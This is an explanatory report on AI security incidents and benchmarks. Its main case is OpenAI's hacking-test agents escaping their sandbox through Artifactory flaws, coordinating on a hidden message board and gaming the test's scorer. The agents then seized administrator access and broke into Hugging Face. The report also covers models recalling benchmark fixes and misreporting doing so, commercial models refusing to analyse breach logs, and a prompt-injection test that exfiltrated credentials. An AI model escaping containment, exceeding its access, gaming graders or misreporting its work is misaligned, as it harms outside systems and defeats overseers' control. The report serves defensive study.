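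Microsoft's post reports no real attacks. It warns that installing a patch doesn't show whether someone had already used the flaw, and it includes searches operators can run on their own records. In its next example, a month later, Microsoft (2026) traced the AutoJack attack to a chain of flaws in AutoGen Studio, an interface for trying out agents.

### LiLCVE: separating the model's part from the software's

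LLaMA-Factory and Semantic Kernel would both appear in a list of "AI vulnerabilities", although only the Semantic Kernel attacks need a model to do anything. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, tried to separate the two kinds. They gathered 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components, and five researchers read the reports by hand. They kept 116 for a dataset called LiLCVE:

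- 41 are "LLM-in-the-loop" vulnerabilities, which an attacker can exploit only through something the model does.
- 75 are "LLM-ecosystem" vulnerabilities, which affect software around a model but need no action by it. A model file that runs code when loaded belongs here.

In 20 of the 41 cases, a program executed code or a formula that the model had written. Another seven involved database queries, seven involved tool calls, and the remaining seven arose when a program displayed or interpreted the model's output unsafely.

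The proportions within the 116 can't be assumed to hold for AI flaws generally. Ma and colleagues set aside 2,772 reports as unrelated to language models, even though all concerned components from a list of AI software. Their definition of an ecosystem vulnerability seems broad enough to include many of these. The 41 are 1.4% of everything they collected, and they found a similar share in an earlier dataset, where 11 of 1,229 flaws needed a model. Most published flaws in AI software are apparently ordinary ones, though attacks on a model may be less likely to receive a CVE number.

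About half of the 41 vulnerabilities that need a model were rated "Critical", a higher share than among the ecosystem flaws. The paper gives two different figures for the gap, 15.5% in its summary and 28.8% in the main text. The ratings are high partly because of the kinds of flaw in the group, since flaws that let an attacker run code normally score high whether or not a model wrote the code.

Ma and colleagues then asked AI agents to repair the flaws, using 20 combinations of agent and model. Flaws that needed a model were harder to fix. In 16 of the 20 combinations, the agent failed on every flaw in at least one category. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function but not both, which means they either broke the feature being repaired or left the flaw open.

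## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: flaws in OpenAI's test infrastructure

In the cases so far, outsiders attacked an operator's system, but the July 2026 attack came from the operator's own models. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models escaped the test environment, took over parts of OpenAI's research systems, and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

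### A test with one permitted way out

The models were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August says it ran the test without the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the most its models could do. Each agent worked in its own container, and OpenAI's network controls blocked direct connections to the internet.

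The agents still had to install software packages, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a program made by JFrog. When an agent requested a package, Artifactory downloaded it from a public registry and stored a copy.

Artifactory was therefore a trust boundary. It had internet access and accepted requests from agents that OpenAI did not allow on the internet, so the agents stayed isolated only as long as Artifactory fetched only packages. Getting a server to fetch an address the attacker chooses is called server-side request forgery, another confused deputy problem.

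Artifactory could also store files, and OpenAI had given many workloads the same login, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could leave files there for each other. One run of Codex had passed instructions to the next in a similar way, through a shared copy of a repository.

### Two months of warnings

The trouble began in training runs, which also used Artifactory. On 8 May an agent got a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files it couldn't reach. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them and failed, but found that it could save a file there. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found the note and added their own. By 26 May, partly with tips from these notes, agents had made Artifactory fetch outside pages for them. An OpenAI team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access at about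 that time.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run use a flaw in Artifactory to become its administrators |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI. Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity overloads Artifactory. Responders discover the administrator-level break-in and take it offline |
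| 6 July | OpenAI starts a rebuilt copy and reports the flaw to JFrog |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt copy and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by AI agents of unknown origin |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data |
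| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads it to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion almost by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, because the attacker had used them.

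The alert of 27 June came two weeks before any agent ran code at Hugging Face. The responders knew about the message board that day, but OpenAI writes that its significance was not apparent to the incident response leaders on 5 and 6 July. They seem to have treated the break-in as a flaw in Artifactory that they could patch before carrying on. Less than two days after the rebuilt copy came online, the agents used a different flaw to get back on the internet.

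OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also quotes this passage. But OpenAI hardly needed hindsight by 5 July, because the agents had taken administrator control of the main service that connected their sandbox to the outside. That was reason enough to keep the tests off until OpenAI understood how they had done it.

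### What JFrog fixed

JFrog confirmed on 27 July that OpenAI's models had found zero-days in the self-hosted version of Artifactory. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) reports that the company released a fix for all customers and had already protected its cloud customers.

According to JFrog's release notes, as reported by ToolsLib (2026), an attacker could chain the flaws into a critical attack if Anonymous Access was on. This setting lets people use Artifactory without logging in; it is off by default, and JFrog advises against it for working systems. OpenAI's report doesn't mention the setting, but it describes agents obtaining anonymous tokens and reading parts of Artifactory's storage without a login. That suggests the setting was on, although JFrog later listed a flaw that could give out an anonymous token even with the setting off.

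The agents did not need Anonymous Access for the June break-in because they had a login from OpenAI, and the flaw let an ordinary user obtain an administrator's token.

Press accounts differ on the number of flaws. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, counts eight credited to OpenAI staff in the notes for one release, while Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* gives nine. JFrog's advisory table has 13 entries dated 27 July, nine of which affect the newest version series. The number probably depends on which release is counted.

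The severity scores understate what such flaws could do to OpenAI. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65925* (2026) gives a score of 6.5, or "Medium", to a flaw that let a user make Artifactory fetch an unintended address and return the reply. People who can log in to Artifactory at an ordinary company usually have internet access already, but in a sandbox that relies on Artifactory to keep its users off the internet, the same flaw lets them get around that restriction. OpenAI doesn't say whether its agents used this flaw.

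JFrog also claims that OpenAI was running a "fully patched system" less than two days after the first security event. JFrog doesn't date that event, and the claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's timeline. Agents had been abusing Artifactory since May, and they used another unknown flaw to take it over again on 13 July, a week after the rebuild.

Thirty more entries followed in August. OpenAI's agents had used one of the flaws listed, CVE-2026-66384, from 9 July to replace a trusted file in Artifactory's storage. Another, CVE-2026-82329, could let a stranger on the network become an administrator under the default configuration. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) cites reports of real attacks using this second flaw, and CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September. JFrog's entry does not connect this second flaw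 to OpenAI's agents, but any operator who uses Artifactory as a barrier should install the fix.

### Damage inside OpenAI

The agents did serious damage to the test itself. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. Within hours of setting up the July message board, the agents worked out how ExploitGym generates the secret strings that prove a task is solved. They wrongly believed the automatic scorer would reject an obvious cheat, so they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. Some replaced the programs they had to attack with easier ones. The file swap in Artifactory was meant to do this, though OpenAI found no evidence that anything loaded the altered copy.

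On 19 July, agents used a recent, publicly known flaw in Linux to take full control of a machine in OpenAI's research environment. They then gained administrator access to the cluster it belonged to and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool OpenAI used to monitor its own security.

In a separate run that day, agents based on a different internal model found a signing key and the means to decrypt it in Artifactory's storage, where earlier agents had left them. They used the key to make themselves administrators again. Files from one run can reach later runs, even in fresh containers, if the containers share a storage service. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products.

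### How the agents got through Hugging Face

The agents reached Hugging Face through the cloud company Modal. One of Modal's customers had published an application that let anyone run code without logging in, and the agents used it as a base. Modal's chief technology officer said that Modal's own platform and isolation were not compromised (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Three kinds of weakness at Hugging Face then let the agents go much further than the files they were looking for.

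Hugging Face's servers open the datasets that users upload so that others can see the first rows. One flaw let a dataset refer to files on the server, and the server then returned its own secrets as if they were data. A second flaw let text in a dataset's configuration run as code, a danger shared by model files that run code when loaded. Hugging Face's initial statement described two ways of running code, but its later timeline and OpenAI's report agree that the first flaw only disclosed files.

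**Credentials.** An agent found 14 working user tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The processing servers also held production credentials. Those credentials gave access to others, including keys for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, source code, internal messaging and private network.

From a processing server, the agents gained full control of the machine it ran on and then reached other clusters. They went from running code on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They used a stolen key to enroll the Modal customer's machine in Hugging Face's private network, which let them past the protection around its source code.

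According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed both dataset flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the exposed credentials and tightened the rules for what may run on its clusters. The attack had taken place over a weekend, and the company also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts. When its staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack, the models refused because the logs were full of hostile commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own machines, and advises other companies to have such a model ready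 before they need it.

### Reconciling the figures

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from Hugging Face's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed. The timeline includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, partly from logs on the Modal customer's machine, so the real total may be higher.

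That period lasts about four and a half days, but Hugging Face also writes of "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure", in a passage that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Both figures fit OpenAI's record, in which the agents spent the first two days preparing elsewhere and first obtained secrets from a Hugging Face server early on 11 July.

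Hugging Face describes the intruder as a single agent. Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 of them joined the attack. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Hugging Face probably describes only one agent because it could see the commands arriving but not the board inside OpenAI where the agents coordinated them.

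OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently related to the test. The two reports are compatible, since the repositories held Hugging Face's own code.

OpenAI's first disclosure named GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells, alongside "an even more capable pre-release model". Greenblatt puts Sol's share of the activity at about 5%. Most of the rest came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

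The number of other victims is less clear. In late July OpenAI counted four affected accounts on four services. Its August report describes only two outside Hugging Face in any detail, the Modal customer's application and an account on an unnamed service where the agents stored files.

### A dangerous model or a badly built sandbox?

Some security specialists saw little new in the incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the lasting lessons are "older than the headline", such as isolating whatever executes code and limiting what each credential can do. The analyst firm Forrester titled its commentary *An AI Security Facepalm*.

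OpenAI accepts that its controls were too weak, but also describes the models' behaviour as misaligned, meaning they pursued the task in ways it had not intended. Greenblatt's figures support this. Agents faked a tool's output in more than 7% of the transcripts, though the fakes were obvious tests and the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive a human. Hugging Face inferred that the models wanted to steal the solutions, while METR and Redwood, who could read the models' reasoning, found that the most common aim was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it.

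The agents were not trying to cause damage for its own sake. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Forlini's readers that every destructive command the agents sent to the cloud service was in a mode that only simulates the result.

The tasks themselves made the agents more likely to cheat. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that these 22% accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to join the message board.

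The behaviour depended on the setup as well as the model. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions could reduce attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. An operator running many agents could not rely on this alone, because a hundredth of 700 agents is still seven, and a single agent found the 14 Hugging Face tokens and shared them with the rest.

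The flaws in the infrastructure may also have made the model more dangerous, because training with them seems to have taught it to look for such flaws. OpenAI trained the main model while agents could use the message board and get online through Artifactory. In training, models sometimes earned rewards after breaking out of the intended setup, and OpenAI found that this sort of probing increased during one run.

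The shared login, the known Linux flaw and the decision to let the June run continue were ordinary security failures that OpenAI could have avoided without knowing about any zero-day. The unknown flaws in Artifactory are harder to blame on OpenAI, because Artifactory is a widely used commercial product and a weaker model would probably not have found several of them. Willison concludes that the best models without guardrails "will find an exploit if there is one to be found". Still, OpenAI was testing whether its models could break software, so it should have assumed that they would attack the complicated software it relied on to contain them.

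No independent investigator has published an assessment of those failures. METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards and the extent of the break-in, so the account of what went wrong inside the test environment comes mainly from OpenAI, though it hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations after such incidents, including checks on whether the developer's fixes address the cause.

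The legal position is also unsettled. Schneier asks why the US government isn't charging OpenAI under its main computer crime law, and compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company. A prosecutor might struggle to prove that OpenAI intended the attack, but that is unlikely to settle who pays for the damage.

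### Test incidents at other companies

According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta both reported in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing. If a test reaches outside systems because someone set it up wrongly, the operator can correct the setting and check that it works. The failure at OpenAI is harder to repair because its network controls did block direct connections, and its agents had to break the software that was allowed through.

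The outsiders whose systems the models entered had no say in any of these tests. A company that tests hacking ability near a live network exposes other people to its mistakes. A separate barrier that doesn't depend on the test's settings would help protect them from both a wrong setting and a flaw in the permitted software.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first responded on 20 July by blocking ExploitGym from running, disabling 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used for messages, and removing 22 administrator accounts they had created. It later removed Artifactory from the research environment. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal model, and it moved the model's files into restricted storage.

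The new design assumes that a model may break any one part of it. Untrusted code must now run in a virtual machine, which separates it from the host more strongly than a container does. Two independent sets of network controls surround the virtual machine, so taking over the sandbox should no longer be enough to get online. High-risk tests may get internet content only from a service that supplies stored copies. OpenAI also regularly uses its own models to attack the research environment and look for new gaps.

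OpenAI has expanded its use of monitors that read a model's reasoning and tool calls and alert staff to signs of an escape. It claims its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI tested the claim on an attack it already understood.

On 27 June, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert and let the agents carry on. The more useful change may therefore be a new rule for the people who receive alerts. OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious warning is false.

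## Moltbook: flaws in code that models write

OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face through flaws in existing software. Models also write a growing share of new software, and anyone can exploit the flaws they leave in it.

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote while people mostly watch. It became famous within days in late January 2026. Tech Edition's *Moltbook exposes user credentials after an AI-built platform flaw* reproduces a 30 January post on X in which the founder, Matt Schlicht, wrote that he "didn't write one line of code" for the site. He wrote that he had an idea for its architecture and AI made it a reality. This way of working is called vibe coding. The user describes the software in plain language and accepts the model's code with little or no review.

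The next day, researchers at Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors and gained access to the entire database within minutes, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*.

### A public key and a missing rule

Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a hosted database service popular with vibe coders because it is easy to set up. A web page can query a Supabase database directly from the visitor's browser, using a key in the page's code. Anyone can read that key, which Supabase designed to be public because it only identifies the project. Row Level Security, a database feature, protects the data with rules about which rows each visitor may read or change. For example, a rule might let users see only their own messages.

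Moltbook had not set up these rules, so the public key worked like an administrator's password. Wiz found about 4.75 million exposed records, including:

- login keys for 1.5 million agents, any of which would let a stranger post as that agent
- personal details of about 17,000 people who owned those agents
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained working credentials for other services, such as OpenAI keys.

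Accounts of the leak differ on how many email addresses were exposed. Fortune (2026), following Wiz, reports more than 35,000, while a news report carried by LexisNexis counts those of just over 6,000 owners. Both are probably right, because Wiz also found 29,631 addresses of people who had signed up for a future product, and adding the 6,000 owners gives roughly 35,600. Most owners presumably had no email address on record.

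Strangers could also change the data. Wiz tested this by editing an existing post. Agents read Moltbook's posts, so an attacker could have put a prompt injection into a popular one and reached thousands of agents, each able to use the tools its owner had given it.

Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook secured the table of agents' keys 83 minutes later and private messages 44 minutes after that. Wiz then noticed that it could still edit posts, and after Moltbook fixed that, Wiz found three more exposed tables. Moltbook made the last fix at 01:00, just under three hours after the report. That is very fast, but the piecemeal repairs suggest that nobody at Moltbook had a list of what needed protecting.

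Jameson O'Reilly, another security researcher, had independently found the same flaw. 404 Media reported that the flaw let anyone take control of the site's agents. Its journalists confirmed that the keys were accessible, according to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*. Wiz deleted the data it had looked at but considers everything posted during the exposure open to question.

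### Did AI authorship cause the flaw?

Ami Luttwak, a cofounder of Wiz, called the flaw a classic byproduct of vibe coding, according to the LexisNexis report. Wiz itself more carefully traces the exposure to a single database setting, and adds that AI tools don't yet account for access controls on a developer's behalf.

Schlicht's post is good evidence that AI wrote the code, but it doesn't show that a person would have written it more safely, because people make the same mistake. In 2018 the developers of Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, served its error log through a route that skipped the login check, so anyone on the network could read the log. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes asking an AI agent to write the same feature. The agent noticed that the route skipped the check and used a different route.

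One example in each direction can't show whether people or models write flawed code more often. A fair comparison would give both the same task, review their code in the same way, and count how often each produced a flaw. That comparison isn't possible with Moltbook because nobody also built the site by hand. A site that a professional team reviewed for a month would differ from Moltbook in how much review it got, as well as in who wrote it.

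The choice of tools may also matter more than whether a person or a model writes the code. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had the two agents build the same web application three times in each of two starting projects, leaving the security decisions open. They ran 33 attacks against the finished code and concluded that the headline scores depended mostly on the framework, the ready-made software underneath the application. Moltbook fits this finding, since a database that denied public access by default would have protected it from careless code, whether a person or a model wrote it.

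Without AI, a founder who wrote no code would have had to hire a programmer or give up, and a programmer might have known about Row Level Security. AI could therefore increase the number of insecure sites even if models' code is as safe as people's.

### Working code and secure code

Researchers can measure how often models write secure code if they give every model the same task. They need functional tests to check that the program does what the user asked, and security tests to check that an attacker can't make it do something else.

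BaxBench, an early benchmark of this kind, has a model write the server side of a web application from scratch, then tests the result with expert-written attacks. Its 392 tasks combine 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks. But most professional programming involves changing existing software. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark that tests models on that kind of work.

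SusVibes has 186 tasks from open-source Python projects. For each, the researchers found a feature that people had written with a security flaw and later fixed. They removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again, without mentioning the flaw. The average project has about 236,000 lines of code, and the average solution changes 175 of them. The agent gets one attempt at each task. Its code counts as working if it passes the functional tests. To count as secure, it must pass both the functional and security tests, because code that does nothing could pass the security tests alone.

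Claude Sonnet 4, running in a research harness called SWE-agent, produced working code on 57.0% of tasks, the highest rate of any agent tested. Its code both worked and was secure on 11.8% of tasks, so almost four fifths of its working solutions contained the flaw.

One of the failures was in Django, a popular framework for building websites. The agent had to write a function that checks passwords at login, a step that is deliberately slow. Some accounts have no usable password, and for those the secure version runs a fake check that takes just as long. The agent's version skipped the fake check and returned immediately. Its result was always correct, so it passed the functional tests, but an attacker could time the replies to tell those accounts from usernames that did not exist. Attackers can use a list of real usernames for phishing and for trying stolen passwords.

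The security company Endor Labs has since run newer models on an updated version of SusVibes. The company's *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* covers models up to May 2026, and *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) gives the September results.

| Harness and model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
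| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

Two of these combinations have the same working rate, 84.9%, but one writes secure code more than twice as often as the other, so a buyer who compared only working rates would miss the difference in security.

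A high rate of working code can also hide a low rate of secure code within a single result. Fable 5.1's percentages imply 179 scored tasks. It produced working code for 156 of them, and 67 of those solutions were secure. A team that accepted every change that passed its tests would have accepted all 156, including 89 with a known kind of flaw. The tests would have rejected only the 23 attempts that did not work.

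Haynes works out the cost of finding those 89. The model's run cost $672. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends half an hour on each of the 156 changes, the review costs $7,800. Haynes expects the gap between the two costs to widen as models get cheaper and produce more code. That seems right as long as people do the reviewing, but he assumes the half hour per change and gives no measurement to support it.

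### What the benchmark can't tell an operator

The trend in the table is encouraging. The scores don't show that models write worse code than people, because the researchers chose each task because people had got it wrong. They checked that the original human-written code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, so it would score 100% for working code and 0% for secure code.

Fable 5.1's 37.4% applies only to these tasks. The share of all its code that is secure may be higher, because much everyday code has nothing in it for an attacker to exploit. But each task tests only for the flaw that its human authors had repaired, so code that passes may still have a different one.

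Small differences in the ranking mean little. Fable 5.1 beat GPT-6 Astra by six tasks, with one attempt each. Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, gives Fable 5.1 a score one task lower, at 36.9%. Endor Labs also reran Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent and got a secure rate of 7.8%, compared with Zhao and colleagues' 11.8%. Scores also depend on the harness. Endor Labs reports 29% for the older Fable 5 in Cursor but 19.6% in Claude Code.

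The tasks come from public projects whose fixes are also public, so a model may have seen the answer in training. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes how Endor Labs noticed this when Claude Opus 4.8 did suspiciously well. Models reproduced long comments from the official fixes word for word and cited CVE numbers that appeared nowhere in the task. In one case, an agent found a fixed copy of the software elsewhere on the test machine and copied it, then claimed that the copy only confirmed what it had already worked out. Endor Labs counted 182 cases of cheating across its tests, 137 of them from memory. After it removed these from the scores and corrected some faulty scoring, Opus 4.8's secure rate in Claude Code fell from 23.5% to 14.5%.

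Whether a remembered repair counts as cheating depends on what the results are used for. If an agent remembers the safe version of a Django function, its operator still gets a safe function. But a new product has no published repair to remember, so the lower figures, which exclude remembered repairs, are the better guide to new code. Excluding them can also change which model ranks higher. With remembered repairs included, Opus 5 has a secure rate of 46.4%, compared with 41.3% for Fable 5.1.

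Endor Labs sells a security tool for coding agents, so low scores help its business, but an independent test had similar results. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (October 2026) uses 150 real vulnerabilities to make 450 tasks in seven programming languages, ranging from filling in one function to rebuilding a whole source tree. The best of six current agents wrote code that was both working and secure on only 25% of the tasks.

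Other current results are much better. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 48 tasks, five times each. When asked only for working code, it produced code that worked 94.2% of the time, and code that both worked and was secure 86.7% of the time. About 8% of the working code was therefore insecure, compared with 57% for Fable 5.1 on SusVibes. The newer model may explain some of the difference, but the tasks probably explain more, since writing a program from a specification is easier than adding a feature to a large project at a point where its own developers made a security mistake. An operator can't take either figure as the risk for their own code.

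Repeated attempts made little difference in that study. Counting a task as solved if any of the five sessions succeeded raised the rate only to 87.5%, or 42 of the 48 tasks. The model seems to have reliably failed the other six.

### Does it help to ask for secure code?

Asking a model for secure code has an inconsistent effect. In the Sonnet 5.5 study, a general request for security raised the share of secure code from 87.1% to 91.2% but lowered the share of working code from 94.2% to 88.8%. As a result, the share that was both secure and working rose only to 87.9%. The study's own system, SecGent, which has the model evaluate its code, reached 93.3%.

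Zhao and colleagues included a general reminder about security in their main tests. They then ran a test in which they also told the agent which type of weakness each task was meant to catch. The secure rate rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, while the working rate fell slightly. Knowing the name of a weakness evidently wasn't enough for the agent to work out where in a large project it would arise.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (November 2026) found a larger benefit from a general instruction, which substantially improved security for all three agents that wrote web servers from scratch. Agents wrote less secure servers when the code already in the project was insecure, and more secure ones when it was secure. The same pattern appeared when five agents worked on existing C and C++ projects. Agents apparently imitate the code around them, as SGLang's developers did when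 they took unsafe code from vLLM. A company that accepts one insecure change may therefore get more like it.

### Counting CVEs in AI-written code

Benchmarks measure flaws in artificial conditions. To count flaws that reached real users, researchers have to work out who wrote the faulty lines.

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* does this for published vulnerabilities in open-source software. It starts with the change that repaired a flaw and uses the Git history to find the earlier change that introduced it. It then looks for signs of an AI tool in that earlier change, such as a line naming the tool as co-author or a bot's email address. Finally, a language model checks whether the change caused the flaw. *Vibe Security Radar* covers May 2025 to March 2026.

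The project acknowledges that it misses AI-written code that leaves no such trace. It counts code as human-written if a developer copied it from a chat window or deleted the co-author line. A tool that signs its work will therefore look more dangerous than one that doesn't. The project can also wrongly attribute a flaw to AI, because a signature shows that a tool helped with a change but not that it wrote the faulty line.

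The method also depends on a published advisory and a visible fix. Moltbook would probably not appear, because its owner fixed a private database on a live website and had no package for anyone to update. The method must miss many other vibe-coded sites for the same reason.

Even a complete count of flaws in AI-written code would not show whether AI writes less secure code than people do, since a rising total may only mean that more people are using AI. If models write half of all new code and cause half of all new flaws, they are no worse than people. A fair comparison would account for how much code each has written, and preferably how much review that code received.

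### AI companies' own software

The makers of AI systems are among the heaviest users of AI-written code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Outsiders cannot check this figure because they do not have access to the necessary records. The figure also does not measure how closely people reviewed the code or how many flaws it contained.

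It is unclear whether this figure is connected with the long series of flaws in Claude Code. The advisories and research reports on those flaws describe what went wrong in the program, but not whether a person or a model wrote the faulty lines.

If Claude writes most of the code, it will probably write most of the flaws too, even if it is more careful than Anthropic's engineers. The useful measure is the number of flaws per line in Claude's code and in the engineers' code, when both go through the same review.

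Anthropic could calculate this, since it has the full history of its code and could trace each repair back to the change that caused the flaw, as the Georgia Tech researchers do for public projects. Outsiders can't do the same for Claude Code, because the source code that Anthropic accidentally published was a single version, presumably without a record of who wrote each part. An AI company is one of the few places where a fair comparison is possible, because people and models there work on the same software and their code goes through the same checks.

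The research on neighbouring code gives these companies a particular reason to check for flaws. When a model writes most of a program, the existing code it draws on is increasingly its own, so an insecure pattern that reviewers miss early on could spread through later work.

### Models that find and repair flaws

Defenders of AI-written code reply that models can also find and repair flaws, faster and more cheaply than people. Results from Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which measures how well models find and patch security bugs, support this. On 5 November 2026, a model called Wonder led with 80.36%, and even Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 75.48%, at $1.25 per test.

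The results are weaker when a model has to search application code for flaws. Vercel's *DeepsecBench* combines the share of real flaws a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. The highest score is 35.58, by GPT-5.6 Sol, so even the best model misses many flaws, raises many false alarms, or both. The same model scores 76.31% on CyberBench, but only 20.1% of its attempts on SusVibes were secure. The scores are on different scales, but they show that a model can be good at repairing bugs and still write new ones when nobody has asked it about security.

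Agents can also fail to repair a flaw after it is found. When Ma and colleagues had agents repair flaws that involve a model's output, most patches either left the flaw open or broke the feature.

A reviewing model could still shorten Haynes's queue of 156 changes by picking out some of the 89 insecure ones. At the detection rates on DeepsecBench, it could not establish that the rest were safe, so someone would have to read the important changes. The model would help most with code that no person was going to read anyway, which includes most vibe-coded sites.

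One request to the database with the public key, made before the site opened, would have exposed Moltbook's flaw, so finding it did not require a good model. Wiz suggests that AI assistants should turn on Row Level Security whenever they set up a Supabase database, and that hosting companies should scan for open databases and exposed credentials. Both measures would protect founders like Schlicht, who can't be expected to ask for a setting they have never heard of.

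## Security practices for AI infrastructure

A safe default would have protected Moltbook regardless of what its founder knew, and much of the current advice on running agents follows the same principle. The operator decides in advance what a deceived agent can do, and ordinary software enforces those limits no matter what the model writes.

An operator could try to stop attackers from deceiving a model, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone will ever fully succeed, because a model reads its instructions and a stranger's email as one sequence of text. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, including filters and special training, and beat most of them over 90% of the time.

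NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* advises designers to "assume prompt injection", which means planning as if an attacker could choose everything the model outputs. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes deterministic controls from probabilistic ones. A blocked network connection is deterministic because it stays blocked however persuasive the attacker is, while a classifier is probabilistic because it catches some attacks and misses others. The Forum expects operators to use both, since strict limits make an agent less useful, but it warns against relying on detection alone.

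### What the agent reads

A screening program can check emails, web pages and tool results before they reach the model. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* recommends doing this live, because once a poisoned result has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Screening slows every call a little. Attackers can also improve their chances by trying repeatedly. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, which a stranger can make for free on a public issue tracker.

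An operator can also restrict whose text the agent reads, for example by letting an email agent open messages only from known senders. This removes most hostile text, but it doesn't work for a support agent, which has to read mail from strangers. A trusted connector can still deliver an untrusted document. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check but loads a poisoned README into the model's context.

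An attack can also come through the user. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher testing the company's defences emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions for Claude Code to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A filter on outside text would not have helped, because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and network connections would have stopped this attack.

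### What the agent may do

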